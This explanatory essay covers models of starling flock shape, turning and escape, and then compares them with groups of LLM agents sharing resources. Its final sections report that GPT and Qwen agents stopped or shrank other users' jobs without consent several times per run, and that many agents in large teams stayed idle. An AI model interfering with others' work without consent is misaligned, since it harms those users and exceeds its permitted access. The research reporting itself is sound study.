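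The roost matters because it makes the flock turn. When Hildenbrandt and colleagues removed its pull, the flock flew straight ahead and became oblong, though less oblong than it did without banking. Removing the roost force also took away the birds' preferred height, and the flock became much thicker, so this test did not isolate the effect of turning.

A better comparison uses the unchanged model. The roost is 300 m across, so a flock flying at 10 m/s can take up to 30 seconds to cross it. A flock of 2,000 birds with the default settings hardly changed shape while crossing the roost on a nearly straight course, but it was compressed and distorted when it reached the edge and turned back. The birds and their preferred height were the same in both cases, which leaves the sharp turn as the cause.

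This also limits what the roost explains about flock shape. In the model, flocks turn sharply because birds have strayed too far from the roost, but the flocks that Attanasi and colleagues tracked turned with no visible cause. Anything that made a flock turn sharply might affect its shape in much the same way.

### Two hundred birds and two thousand

Hemelrijk and Hildenbrandt also compared flocks of 200 and 2,000 birds. The birds in both flocks had the same weight, wings, rules and roost, but the smaller flock hardly changed shape. In the 2009 comparison, its height and proportions varied less, and its volume varied less even as a percentage of the average. It was also closer to a ball.

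Part of the explanation is that the birds in a small flock are all in much the same surroundings at any moment. A small flock is about 20 m long, so if it flies lengthwise, its last bird crosses the edge of the roost 2 seconds after its first. In a flock 50 m long, the delay is 5 seconds, which is more than enough time for the first bird to finish a 90-degree turn like the one above. Some birds are then banking, losing height and heading back while others are still flying outwards. When they meet, the flock compresses and its proportions change.

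Coordination also weakens across a large flock. Polarisation within each bird's neighbourhood is the same in flocks of all sizes, but polarisation of the whole flock falls as the flock grows. The groups that move together are larger in bigger flocks, but their directions also differ more from one another. An observer who watched only one modelled starling and its nearest neighbours would see the same polarisation in a small flock and a large one, and could not tell from this that one flock was much more changeable than the other.

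Flock shape is often explained by how the animals move. *Self-organization of collective escape in pigeon flocks*, a later modelling paper, attributes realistic group shapes to the details of movement, meaning flying as opposed to swimming. Flight is necessary for starling-like shapes in StarDisplay, but the result above shows that it can't be the whole explanation, because 200 modelled starlings fly exactly as 2,000 do.

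The effect of size is less certain in real flocks. The team that photographed starlings over Rome concluded that a flock has fixed proportions whatever its size. Hildenbrandt and colleagues disagreed, citing their own videos, and suspected that the Rome team had selected large flocks that were flying straight. Hildenbrandt's team had to select similar moments from the simulation to match the Rome data. But real flocks of 200 birds change shape more than simulated ones do, so the model probably makes small flocks too static, perhaps because nothing from outside disturbs the simulated birds.

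### Six or seven neighbours, fifty, or one

Hemelrijk and Hildenbrandt kept the simulated flock at 2,000 birds but had each bird react to its 50 nearest neighbours instead of six or seven. The flock's shape became nearly constant.

With 50 neighbours, two birds some distance apart react to many of the same birds, so they tend to do the same thing. Polarisation rose both in the neighbourhood of each bird and across the flock, and the groups that moved together became larger. The correlation length increases with the length of the flock in both versions of the model, and the slope of that increase shows how far coordination reaches:

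| | Increase in correlation length per metre of flock length |
|---|---|
| Real starlings | 0.35 m |
| Model, 6.5 neighbours | 0.44 m |
| Model, 50 neighbours | 0.79 m |

When flock length increases from 20 m to 50 m, the correlation length grows by about 13 m with 6.5 neighbours and by about 24 m with 50 neighbours. Adding neighbours therefore makes the model less like real starlings.

Taken together with the experiment on size, this result suggests that perhaps the share of the flock a bird reacts to matters more than the number of neighbours. Six or seven neighbours are about 3 per cent of a flock of 200, and fifty are 2.5 per cent of a flock of 2,000. Both flocks were nearly static. In the flock that changed shape most, each bird reacted to only 0.3 per cent of the others. Three flocks are too few to establish that the share matters more, but the idea fits the statement by Hemelrijk and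 Hildenbrandt that interactions in a small flock are more global.

In the experiment with 50 neighbours, the birds also flew closer together and the flock took up less space, so crowding could account for some of the loss of shape variability. The birds probably flew closer together because separation averages the pushes from all the neighbours. Most of the 50 are too far away to push much, so the average push is weaker.

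The 2015 study of birds that avoid only one neighbour did not have this problem, because Hemelrijk and Hildenbrandt readjusted the reach of the separation force to keep the average distance to the nearest neighbour the same. In a flock of 1,246 birds, the reach was 1.96 m when each bird avoided six or seven others and 1.75 m when it avoided only one.

Besides how far the birds moved about inside the flock, the study measured how quickly they exchanged neighbours. For the M nearest neighbours of each bird, Hemelrijk and Hildenbrandt counted how many were still among its M nearest after a time t, and averaged over all N birds:

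Q_M(t) = (1 / N) × sum of M_i(t) / M

If a bird still has four of its original six neighbours, the share it has kept is 4/6, or 0.67. Neighbours changed faster when birds avoided only one neighbour, and this faster rate was closer to the measurements from real flocks whether M was 4 or 6.

A bird that avoids only one neighbour has no opposing pushes to weaken its avoidance, so it loses its old neighbours sooner and is less well aligned with those around it. The whole flock becomes less orderly, so its members drift further and it takes up more space, even though the average distance to the nearest neighbour is the same. Hemelrijk and Hildenbrandt also tried intermediate numbers of avoided neighbours. The results changed steeply between one neighbour and several, then levelled off, so avoiding four is much like avoiding seven.

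The same reduction would be harmful in the attraction rule, because the flock split up when each modelled bird was attracted to fewer than six or seven neighbours. The 2011 comparison between 6.5 and 50 neighbours changed the number for all three rules at once, so it cannot show which rule was responsible. The 2015 study does not settle this either, because it measured movement and volume but not shape variability, and its flocks had no roost to turn them.

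### The prediction about speed

Only the prediction about speed failed, because more variable speed made flock shape more static. The prediction had seemed reasonable because birds that speed up while others slow down are behaving differently, and every other source of local difference made shape less stable.

This was hard to test with modelled starlings because deleting the speed control force made their speed only slightly more variable. The coefficient of variation of speed (the standard deviation divided by the mean) rose from 0.01 to 0.015. At 10 m/s, that is a typical deviation of 0.15 m/s instead of 0.10 m/s. Drag and thrust steady the speed even without that force. At 11 m/s, they alone slow a modelled bird by 0.6 m/s every second, compared with 1 m/s every second from speed control.

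Such a small change did not visibly affect how the flock's shape varied in sharp turns. Only when flocks turned mildly above the roost did those of almost all sizes become more oblong in the direction of travel. In the University of Groningen's *Researchers unravel the magic of flocks of starlings* (2011), Hemelrijk said more broadly that flocks in the model lengthen when speed varies more, without mentioning that this happened only in mild turns.

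The main evidence comes from a different model, Hemelrijk and Hildenbrandt's simulation of fish. The fish can vary their speed much more than the simulated starlings because their model has none of the forces of flight. When Hemelrijk and Hildenbrandt weakened the fish's speed control, the coefficient of variation of speed rose from 0.05 to 0.20, and the school's length-to-width ratio rose from about 1.1 to almost 3.5.

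A school of fish with variable speed stayed oblong when it turned. Fish on the inside of the turn came close to one another and slowed down to avoid collisions. Those on the outside fell behind and sped up to stay with the others. The school therefore made a parallel turn, although the model had no rule for one, and each fish kept roughly the same place in the school. When Hemelrijk and Hildenbrandt made the fish hold an almost constant speed, the school was about as long as it was wide, and the fish changed places when it turned, as starlings do.

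Variable speed makes individuals behave differently, but in a turn these differences keep the group's shape the same, because the outer fish has to speed up to stay beside the inner one. Hemelrijk and Hildenbrandt had mistakenly treated all local differences as disturbances.

The people who wrote the model's rules correctly predicted the effects of four changes out of five, but this record is weaker than it sounds because they already knew roughly what three of the changes would do. By 2009, Hildenbrandt and colleagues had switched off banking, removed the roost and compared 200 birds with 2,000. The earlier paper had not reported the other two changes, to neighbours and speed, and one of those two predictions was wrong.

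In 2009, Hildenbrandt and colleagues came close to the right answer about speed. They speculated that birds which barely change speed must fly paths of equal length in a turn, so the flock's orientation to its direction of travel has to change. This implies that more variable speed should make the orientation more stable. The general hypothesis of 2011 implied the opposite, and only a simulation showed which was correct. Five predictions are too few to estimate how often experts get such things wrong, but they show that a plausible principle can work for several parts of a system and fail for another.

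It is less clear how far the result applies to starlings, because it depends mostly on simulated fish, which differ from the simulated birds in more than how much their speed can vary. The result would also be hard to check in real flocks, because the birds in them can't vary their speed much either. *Marginal speed confinement resolves the conflict between correlation and control* (2021) describes speed differences between birds in natural flocks as moderate, and attributes this to aerodynamic and biomechanical constraints of flight. Hemelrijk and Hildenbrandt proposed comparing species instead. If they are right, fish should vary their speed more than birds do, and fish on the inside of a turning school should slow down.

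### The same rules in every flock

In all the bird experiments of 2011, the same formulas and weights determined how the birds were attracted to, aligned with and avoided their neighbours. Someone who knew only these rules would have made the same forecast for a flock that stretches along the edge of the roost, a small flock that hardly changes, and a large one that is squeezed each time it turns. The differences came from how the birds flew, how many neighbours they reacted to, how many birds there were, and whether something made them turn.

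The effect of each cause depends on the others, so their effects can't simply be added together. A sharp turn distorts a flock of 2,000 much more than a flock of 200, but only if the birds bank and each follows few neighbours. Hemelrijk and Hildenbrandt found large changes in volume only when the flock was large and each bird interacted with few neighbours. Someone who tested banking in a small flock might therefore badly underestimate its effect on shape variability in a large one.

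## What the starling models leave unsettled

Nobody can stop a real starling from banking or make it follow fifty neighbours instead of seven, so these changes were tested in a model, StarDisplay. The experiments explain the shapes of modelled flocks, and they apply to real birds only as far as the model resembles them. Whether it resembles them in flock shape is disputed, because the team that photographed starlings over Rome reported that flocks have nearly constant proportions.

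### Do starling flocks keep their proportions?

In the ten flocks that Ballerini and colleagues measured, the thickness, middle dimension and longest dimension had an average ratio of 1 : 2.8 : 5.6. These proportions did not depend significantly on the number of birds or the volume of the flock. Thickness grew almost exactly in proportion to the cube root of the volume (R² = 0.97), as it would if all flocks had the same shape and differed only in size.

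These proportions are only loosely "constant". The longest dimension was 4.0 to 6.9 times the thickness and 1.4 to 2.9 times the middle dimension. The correlation with volume is also weaker evidence of constant proportions than it looks, because the largest flock had 36 times the volume of the smallest. Over such a range, large flocks would be much thicker than small ones even if their proportions varied a good deal.

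Hildenbrandt and colleagues objected that the Rome team had selected large flocks flying straight, and they were right about the size. Ballerini and colleagues had selected flocks of more than 400 birds, so their data don't cover flocks of 200, which hardly change shape in StarDisplay.

Four of the ten flocks turned while the cameras were running, so the objection was wrong about turning. One, a flock of 781 birds, began its turn with its long side across the direction of travel and ended with that side along it. Seen from above, the flock stayed about a third longer than it was wide. Ballerini and colleagues report the same behaviour in the other three, which had between 534 and 1,360 birds.

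These turns show that a real flock of several hundred starlings can turn without visible distortion. They don't refute StarDisplay, whose flocks also keep their proportions when all the birds start turning together.

The recordings could not have settled the matter anyway, because the cameras' memory filled up after eight seconds, too soon to see how a flock's shape varies over a minute. *Causal Entropy, Control and Leadership Dynamics* (2026) also points out that tracking birds with several cameras works only if the flock is sparse enough to see through. If turns compress real flocks as they do modelled ones, the birds are hardest to track during turns, which are the moments of greatest interest.

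Hildenbrandt and colleagues proposed measuring whether a real flock's proportions change over time, whether turns are the main cause of those changes when no predator is near, and whether small flocks differ from large ones. Papadopoulou, Hildenbrandt and colleagues (2026) still described the available measurements as very limited when they tested a newer model in *A mechanistic understanding of collective escape in starling flocks*.

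The comparison also has a weakness on the model's side. Ballerini and colleagues suggested that real flocks are flat because climbing takes a bird more energy than flying level. The birds in StarDisplay also tend to fly level, but this did not flatten their flocks. A pull towards a preferred height flattened them instead, and Hildenbrandt and colleagues called this solution arbitrary. The pull affects both of the ratios they compared with the Rome data, because both include the flock's thickness.

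The ratio of a flock's longest dimension to its middle one excludes thickness. Based on the published figures, this ratio averages about 2.0 in the model and 1.9 in the flocks in Rome. The match in average proportions therefore isn't due to the arbitrary pull alone.

### Models that leave out flight

Physicists have explained other properties of starling flocks using simulated birds that have no weight, lift or wings. One such property is how far the birds' directions agree across the flock at a given moment. Bialek, Cavagna and colleagues (2011), in *Statistical mechanics for natural flocks of birds*, began with a single measurement, the average agreement in direction between a bird and its nearest neighbours. Many probability distributions would match that measurement. They chose the most random of these, called the maximum entropy distribution, because it assumes the least about anything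 they had not measured:

P is proportional to exp[(J / 2) × sum of s_i · s_j]

P is the probability of a set of flight directions, and s_i is an arrow of length one pointing in bird i's direction of flight. The product s_i · s_j is 1 when two birds fly the same way and falls as their directions diverge. The sum covers every bird and its n_c nearest neighbours, and J is the strength of alignment. A set of directions is therefore more probable when neighbours agree. The same formula describes atoms in a magnet.

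In one snapshot of 1,246 starlings, the average agreement between neighbours was 0.996. This fixed the interaction strength, J, at about 46, and the best-fitting number of interacting neighbours, n_c, was 11. With nothing left to adjust, Bialek and colleagues' formula correctly predicted how similarity in direction declines with distance across the whole flock, as well as correlations among sets of four birds. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024), a review, adds that even a model fitted to the distant correlations has short-range interactions.

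Over all the flocks, n_c averaged about 21, well above the earlier figure of six or seven neighbours. Bialek and colleagues therefore tested their method on simulated birds whose number of neighbours they knew, and it gave nearly three times the true number. They think this is because birds move about and meet new neighbours, while the formula treats them as fixed in place. Correcting for this lowers the estimate for the real starlings to about 7.8 neighbours.

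In this calculation, each bird only has to align with a few neighbours, but it takes every bird's position as given, so it cannot predict the flock's shape. It also takes as given the directions of the birds at the edge, and those birds may be reacting to something outside the flock.

Alignment alone does not explain how a turn spreads. Attanasi, Cavagna and colleagues (2013), in *Superfluid transport of information in turning flocks of starlings*, filmed 12 turning flocks at 170 frames a second and ranked the birds by when each one turned. Since a turn starts with a few birds close together, by the time r birds have turned in a flock with ρ birds per cubic metre, it has travelled a distance of roughly

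x = (r / ρ)^(1/3)

The distance a turn had spread through the flock increased in proportion to time, at between 10 and 20 m/s depending on the flock, and the last birds turned almost as sharply as the first. If birds only aligned with their neighbours, a turn would spread like heat, weakening as it travelled and covering a distance that grew only with the square root of time. A turn that crossed the first 10 m in one second would then take nine seconds to cross 30 m, compared with about three in the real flocks.

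The alignment models allow a bird to reverse its direction in a single step if its neighbours have done so. Attanasi and colleagues instead gave each bird a resistance, χ, to changing how tightly its path curves. Neighbours can then alter the rate at which a bird is turning, but cannot instantly alter its heading φ. The equation for the heading becomes that of a wave:

∂²φ/∂t² = c² × ∇²φ, where c² = a² × J / χ

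The left side is the acceleration of the bird's heading, and ∇²φ measures how far the heading differs from those around it. The wave travels at speed c, and a is the distance between neighbours. Since c rises with the strength of alignment J, turns should spread faster through better-aligned flocks, as they did in the 12 flocks (R² = 0.74).

Later experiments have complicated this explanation. Inertia of this kind should also make small, spontaneous wobbles travel as waves, producing two peaks in the frequency spectrum of the birds' velocity fluctuations. *Collective Turns in Spinless Flocks* (2025) reports that real flocks do not have these peaks. It drops the standard alignment framework and explains turns in another way. *Spin-Waves without Spin-Waves* (2025) keeps inertia and proposes that small wobbles die out, but that one bird's full change of direction is large enough to spread.

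Speed needs a different addition. If one starling flies slightly faster than average, birds far away in the flock tend to do so as well, however long the flock is. Flocks of all sizes nevertheless average about 12 m/s. *Marginal speed confinement resolves the conflict between correlation and control* examines why most models cannot reproduce both facts. Like StarDisplay, they push a bird back towards its preferred speed v₀ in proportion to its deviation. The distance over which speeds are correlated grows as this push gets weaker, so a large flock needs a very weak push, of strength g. But the typical speed of a flock of N birds is then

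s = (v₀ / 2) × (1 + √(1 + 4T / (N × g × v₀²)))

where T is the amount of random disturbance. There are more possible velocities at high speeds than at low ones, so disturbances raise the speed of the flock unless something restrains it. Suppose T / (g × v₀²) is 100. A flock of 1,000 would fly 9 per cent faster than v₀, but a flock of ten would fly nearly four times as fast.

The proposed solution is a push back toward the preferred speed that is almost zero for small deviations and very strong for large ones. Near the preferred speed, doubling the deviation makes the push eight times as strong, instead of twice. Simulations with this rule matched both the correlations and the average speeds of real flocks of 10 to 2,500 birds. According to the paper, other mechanisms might do equally well. Its simulations leave out drag and thrust, which help to steady the speed in StarDisplay, so they don't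 show that StarDisplay itself fails.

These simulated birds fly in a box, and any bird that leaves through one side comes back through the opposite one, so the flock has no edge or shape. Each bird also reacts to every other bird within a fixed distance. Real starlings do not, but this rule is quicker to compute and makes little difference when density is constant. It would be a serious mistake in a model of an attack, where it can determine whether the flock breaks up.

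| Group property | What each bird has to do | What the model can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in direction at one moment | Align with a few neighbours | Flight, and how the birds came to be where they are |
| Spread of a turn, in the 2013 theory | Align, and resist sudden changes in the curve of its path | Lift, gravity, differences in speed |
| Correlated speeds around a normal average | Match its neighbours' velocity, and correct large deviations in speed much more strongly than small ones | Lift, banking, the edge of the flock |
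| Changing proportions, in StarDisplay | Follow few neighbours, bank, and keep a nearly constant speed | Flapping, wind, wakes |

The amount of detail a model needs about each starling therefore depends on which property of the flock it is meant to predict. Alignment is enough to predict the birds' directions in a snapshot, and adding aerodynamics would not usefully improve that prediction. But this success does not show that alignment explains flocks in general, because an alignment model gives the wrong speed for the spread of a turn and does not predict the flock's shape.

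### Flocks chased by a robotic falcon

None of these models includes a predator, although starling flocks change shape rapidly when a falcon hunts them. Real attacks are hard to film because they are unpredictable, so Papadopoulou and colleagues used footage of attacks by the RobotFalcon, a remote-controlled robot that looks like a peregrine falcon and is the same size. A pilot steered it using a camera on its back, while a second camera filmed from the ground. In 2019 it chased 19 flocks of about 20 to 2,000 starlings over farmland in the north of the Netherlands.

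In ten of the 19 flocks, at least two patterns of escape occurred at the same time. In one sequence, most of the flock turned back while the birds at the bottom dived. The flock stretched into a tall column and then into two groups joined by a thin string of birds, which observers call a cordon. The lower group kept diving and split off.

The footage supports the idea behind the StarDisplay experiments, that a flock changes shape when birds in different parts of it behave differently, but it doesn't show how much the shape changed. The ground camera had to move to follow the birds, which ruled out three-dimensional tracking, and the researchers identified the patterns by eye.

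To find out what could produce these patterns, Papadopoulou and colleagues built a new model, StarEscape. Each modelled starling follows its seven nearest neighbours but avoids only the nearest one, an idea taken from the 2015 study of how birds mix within a flock. Each also has a level of alertness, which rises when the predator is close and then fades. An alert bird updates its steering every 20 milliseconds instead of every 50, and has some probability of escaping, either by a level turn of about 180 degrees or by a dive. Its neighbours copy the manoeuvre but adapt it to their own positions. For example, birds closer to the predator dive more steeply.

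The columns, cordons and splits emerged from these rules. A flock split when a turn spread too slowly to reach all of it, or when two birds began turning in opposite directions and each drew its own followers. Dives stretched the flock into a column, because the birds nearest the predator moved down first. If the predator approached the lower half, some birds in the middle were drawn toward their diving neighbours but did not dive themselves, and these birds formed the cordon.

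### The same rules at different densities

In StarEscape, a flock can be compact or diluted under the same parameters, depending on what has just happened to it. As the predator approaches, the birds react more often and the flock draws together, although their attraction to one another has not increased. When they turn to escape, those that turn inwards come closer to their neighbours, and the flock gets denser still. The birds are then so close that they move apart, and the flock expands. The average distance between nearest neighbours is greater after the turn than before it, even at the same reaction time.

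When the predator leaves, the simulated birds go back to reacting every 50 ms. The dense flock then spreads out into a different shape from the one it had before the attack. Real flocks in the footage also spread out as they moved away from the RobotFalcon, but without measured distances the match is only rough.

This is history dependence, or hysteresis, which means that a group's present state depends on its earlier states as well as on its current rules and conditions. The birds don't have to remember anything, because the past affects the flock through where they are now, how they are moving and how alert they are. To simulate what the flock does next, someone who knows the rules, the number of birds and the falcon's position also needs either these details for every bird or the flock's history. An observer of a real flock rarely knows even the first three things.

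The effect in StarEscape may not last long. Papadopoulou and colleagues describe the states as temporary, and a flock still expanding after a turn may just be returning to its usual density. They also cite more durable examples. In an earlier model of fish, the same parameters produce either a school that circles in place or one that travels in one direction, depending on whether the group was orderly beforehand. Army ants bridge gaps with their bodies, and a bridge over a gap of a given width contains more ants if the gap has been narrowing than if it has been widening.

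### Working back from a pattern to a rule

StarEscape reproduces patterns seen in real flocks, but Papadopoulou and colleagues warn that different individual rules can produce the same pattern. A good match therefore does not guarantee that starlings follow the model's rules. The competing explanations of turns are one example. Another is the model in *Causal Entropy, Control and Leadership Dynamics*, which is of a different kind from the standard alignment models but produces flocks quantitatively similar to those of starlings.

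Papadopoulou and colleagues list drag but not lift among the forces on a modelled bird in StarEscape, and they report that the model's flocks vary in shape much as real ones do, even without a predator. They illustrate this variation with pictures but don't measure it, so it is only a hint that flocks could vary in this way without all of StarDisplay's aerodynamics.

A model can still narrow the possibilities. When a falcon attacks a large flock, a dark band often sweeps across it, away from the falcon. Observers had presumed the band was a wave of birds bunching together, but the flocks were too far away for anyone to see what each bird was doing. In *What underlies waves of agitation in starling flocks*, Hemelrijk, van Zuidam and Hildenbrandt (2015) tested possible manoeuvres in StarDisplay by making the bird at the back escape and varying what the others copied.

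When the other birds copied a zigzag, rolling to one side and then the other, two dark bands crossed the flock. Copying a roll to one side and back produced a single band. No band appeared when they copied a burst of forward speed, or when they copied nothing and only kept coordinating with their neighbours. When Hemelrijk and colleagues replaced the bird-shaped bodies with spheres and repeated the roll to one side and back, the band disappeared. The band had been dark because a rolling bird shows more of its wings to someone watching from the side.

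The starling models are good evidence against the particular alternatives tried, but weaker evidence that real starlings roll, because the models included only two kinds of manoeuvre and birds might bunch together in some other way. The speed of the band doesn't show which manoeuvre the birds use either. Real bands travel at about 13.4 m/s. If each bird copies a neighbour 1.1 m away after a reaction time of 0.076 seconds, the band should travel at about 14.5 m/s (1.1 / 0.076), whatever manoeuvre the birds are copying.

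The two explanations differ in how the band should look from other angles. Bunched birds should look darker from any angle, but a bird that rolls shows less of its wings to someone directly below. Filming the same wave from the side and from underneath might therefore distinguish the two explanations.

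## What the specification of an AI agent leaves out

Researchers have to infer a starling's rules from how flocks move, but anyone who has an LLM agent's specification can read how it should behave before it joins a group. The specification helps only a little in predicting what the group will do, because it leaves out much of what affects this.

### What the Model Spec and a system prompt contain

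AI developers around the world have begun to publish "model specs", documents that describe how they intend their models to behave. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) found little independent guidance on how to write them.

OpenAI published the latest version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Its guidance follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the guidance is arranged this way because models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), harm minimisation includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of an action, and care includes attending to the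 circumstances of the people the action affects.

OpenAI's Model Spec uses a "chain of command" to rank conflicting instructions. Neither developers nor users can override the hard safety rules, but users can override many of the defaults. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found this ranking essentially unchanged from the previous version. Some additions are relevant to groups of agents. For example, a model must not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden task.

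Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what a model should do in hard cases. Hard cases often arise when resources are shared. A model whose user wants a job finished tonight should be faithful to that user but also consider the people whose jobs won't run if this one does. The five values are relevant to that choice but don't determine it.

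OpenAI doesn't present its Model Spec as a full account of what its models will do. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that the Spec describes "the model, not the entire product", which also has features such as memory and monitoring. OpenAI usually writes the Spec for behaviour it expects up to three months ahead. Its models don't fully follow the Spec, because training can lag behind revisions, accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, miss unusual situations, or generalise in unintended ways.

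A system prompt is more specific, but often covers only one agent's own work. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) prints the complete prompt of an agent that works for a researcher called Nadia in one of its simulations. The prompt describes the agent as an expert coding assistant and lists four tools, for reading files, running commands, editing and writing, with a note that there may be others. It also contains instructions for making precise edits, a request for concise answers, the date and the working directory. It does not mention any other agent.

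### What deployment adds

Nadia is one of four researchers with 92 jobs to run on a shared computer cluster. The jobs call an LLM, and their usage is measured in tokens, which are short pieces of text. Together they need 288 million tokens, but the shared budget is 100 million. The group can use at most 400,000 tokens a minute, and at that rate the budget would run out in 250 minutes. Nadia's agent learns about its situation from her opening message, two files and a set of extra tools. With these tools it can start, resize, cancel and stop jobs, including other people's.

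Whoever sets up the group also decides how many agents it has, whether they can exchange messages, and whether one is in charge. Each agent in this simulation has a separate memory and at first has information only about what its own user wants. Timing also matters, because an agent that starts its jobs early leaves fewer tokens for one that starts late.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, describe an agent in a team by its model, role and tools, the agents it can contact and the tasks it starts with. Two agents with the same model and role can still differ in the other three. The software they built for running teams can also let all the agents work at once or make them take turns in rounds, and a reader can't tell which from an agent's instructions.

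### Where the comparison with starlings fails

These deployment conditions have rough counterparts in StarDisplay, and each comparison breaks down at some point.

| In StarDisplay | Counterpart for an LLM agent | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction set: the six or seven nearest birds | The agents whose messages or work it sees | A neighbour affects a bird's steering by a fixed formula. The effect of a message depends on when it arrives and how the agent interprets it |
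| Flight constraints: banking and near-constant speed | Delays, available tools, spending limits | Flight physics is fixed and known. An operator can change a software limit at any time |
| Roost: birds that stray too far turn back | A shared budget, calendar or task | Birds don't use up the roost. Agents can use up a budget |

Because AI agents are software, a forecast for a group of them can go out of date as soon as somebody changes a setting. But an operator who finds a harmful delay can also remove it, which nobody can do with the physical limits on a starling's reaction time.

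LLM agents may also reason about one another. An agent may notice a problem but leave it alone because it seems to be someone else's responsibility, whereas a modelled starling never holds back from turning because it expects another bird to turn instead.

AI agents in a group are often copies of one model. Copies of an LLM can make the same choice without interacting, because they were trained on the same text. The birds in StarDisplay are also identical, but they move alike mainly because they react to one another.

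*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) isolates this effect in groups of nine agents. Each agent separately requested resource A, requested resource B or waited. A group could finish all eight of its jobs only if at least six agents requested A and at least two requested B. Each agent's prompt contained a number. In one arrangement, all nine agents in a group saw the same number, and in the other, each saw a different one. Both arrangements used the same 216 prompts and differed only in how the prompts were assigned to groups.

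One of the four models requested A about as often in both arrangements (158 and 160 times). In the mixed arrangement, however, its choices varied within each group, which let nine of the 24 groups finish all their jobs. To predict this, someone who knew every prompt and how often the model chose A would also have needed to know which agents were grouped together. The experiment used a single set of 24 numbers, so the size of the effect might differ with another set.

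### One agent for each user, or one for everybody

Paliskara and colleagues studied what happens when several people share a resource. They compared a coordinator, one agent that receives every user's request, with a team in which each user has a separate agent. Agents could exchange messages in some teams but not in "silent" ones. In the simulation with Nadia, the system prompt was the same in every arrangement except for the name of the working directory.

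The study covered 77 scenarios in four settings, normally with 20 runs of each scenario in each arrangement. It used up to five models: Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra from OpenAI, and Qwen3.8-max. The coordinator did better than the team with messages in every setting, as the results for Opus 5 illustrate:

| Setting | What the users share | Measure | Coordinator | Team with messages |
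|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research jobs | A token budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Software release | One or two machines for testing code | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic | A full appointment calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |
| Group orders and bookings | A food order, reservation or trip | One user's special request honoured | About twice the team's rate | – |

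The scoring of the research jobs shows how agents that serve their own users well can produce a poor result for the group. Some jobs have ten parts, and each additional part is worth less than the one before. The first three parts are worth 2.6, 2.0 and 1.7 points, and all ten together are worth 10. Suppose three equally important users each have such a job, and the budget covers nine parts. If one agent uses the whole budget for its own user, the group earns 9.85 points. If each agent completes three parts, the group earns

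3 × (2.6 + 2.0 + 1.7) = 18.9 points

The agents never saw these values and had to judge importance from the deadlines and consequences that users described. The coordinator had to do the same, but it could compare all the requests.

Most agents in the larger teams did nothing. In teams of four, 66 per cent of Sonnet 5 agents took some action, but in teams of sixteen only 10 per cent did. For GPT-5.6-sol the share fell from 82 to 25 per cent. The larger teams also had different scenarios, so team size may not account for the whole decline. A modelled starling cannot stay inactive like this. Nobody could have predicted the decline from Nadia's system prompt, which is the same for a team of four and a team of sixteen.

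Paliskara and colleagues then added a lead agent, which had no jobs of its own, to direct the others. Claude teams with a lead did better at every size than teams without one. When the researchers also instructed the lead to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator, but teams of sixteen did not. This fits the explanation that no agent in the original teams had taken responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most.

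The models also differed widely in how often their agents interfered with other users' jobs. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank these jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually had higher scores than other runs of the same scenario, so it may have helped the group while harming particular users. The GPT models predate the October Model Spec, so their behavior is not a test of it. But it is hard to see how anyone could derive a figure like 3.9 or 7.1 from a commitment to both faithfulness and care.

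#### When messages help and when they don't

Letting agents exchange messages had opposite effects in two of the settings, much as the effect of banking differed between large and small flocks. In the research setting, Opus 5 teams reached 30 per cent of the best possible value with messages and 7 per cent without them. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams succeeded 69.5 per cent of the time with messages and 81.0 per cent without them on the same scenarios. The clinic's agents could all read shared patient notes, so teams without messages could still communicate indirectly.

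Most of the Opus 5 teams' failures in the clinic did not come from a lack of information. In half of the scenarios, the facts that made a patient's case urgent arrived over several calls. When teams missed an urgent patient in these scenarios, at least one agent had all the facts by the end of the run in 80 per cent of cases. The agents often booked these patients for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

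Better instructions largely fixed this. Paliskara and colleagues told every agent not to give urgent patients an alternative to a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent for Opus 5 and from 65.3 to 91.8 per cent for Sonnet 5. Both of the higher rates exceed the coordinator's, but the coordinator had not received the new instructions. A specification can therefore correct a group failure, but the researchers wrote this correction after studying how the teams behaved.

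In the group orders and bookings, agents often checked out before a user's special request reached them. One user in each scenario had such a request, for example to order only a side dish. In 94 to 99 per cent of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, somebody had sent the request to the agent that placed it. But the message entered that agent's context (the text it was working from) before checkout in only 47 to 67 per cent. Teams honoured the request in 56 to 68 per cent of runs when the message arrived in time and in 19 to 36 per cent when it did not.

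Written rules against checking out early and overriding other agents helped the Claude teams, but they still performed well below the coordinator. In a separate test, Paliskara and colleagues repeated failed runs with software that blocked the checkout while messages were unread. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73 per cent of these runs, compared with 46 per cent when the runs were repeated without the block. For Sonnet 5 the figures were 62 and 30 per cent. The block is more like a flight constraint than a coordination rule, because it limits what an agent can do regardless of what the agent intends.

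These results have several limitations. The coordinator had every request in one context, so its advantage reflects better information as well as fewer agents. LLMs helped write all the scenarios, which were designed to make the users' wishes compete. A Claude model judged whether agents had consented to interference, and nobody compared its judgements with human ones. The researchers calculated the main outcomes from records of what the agents did, so those outcomes don't depend on such judgements.

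### Who checks the whole system?

The agents in *Worse Together* served different users. Srinivasan and colleagues removed that source of conflict by giving all the agents in a team a shared task. They ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models.

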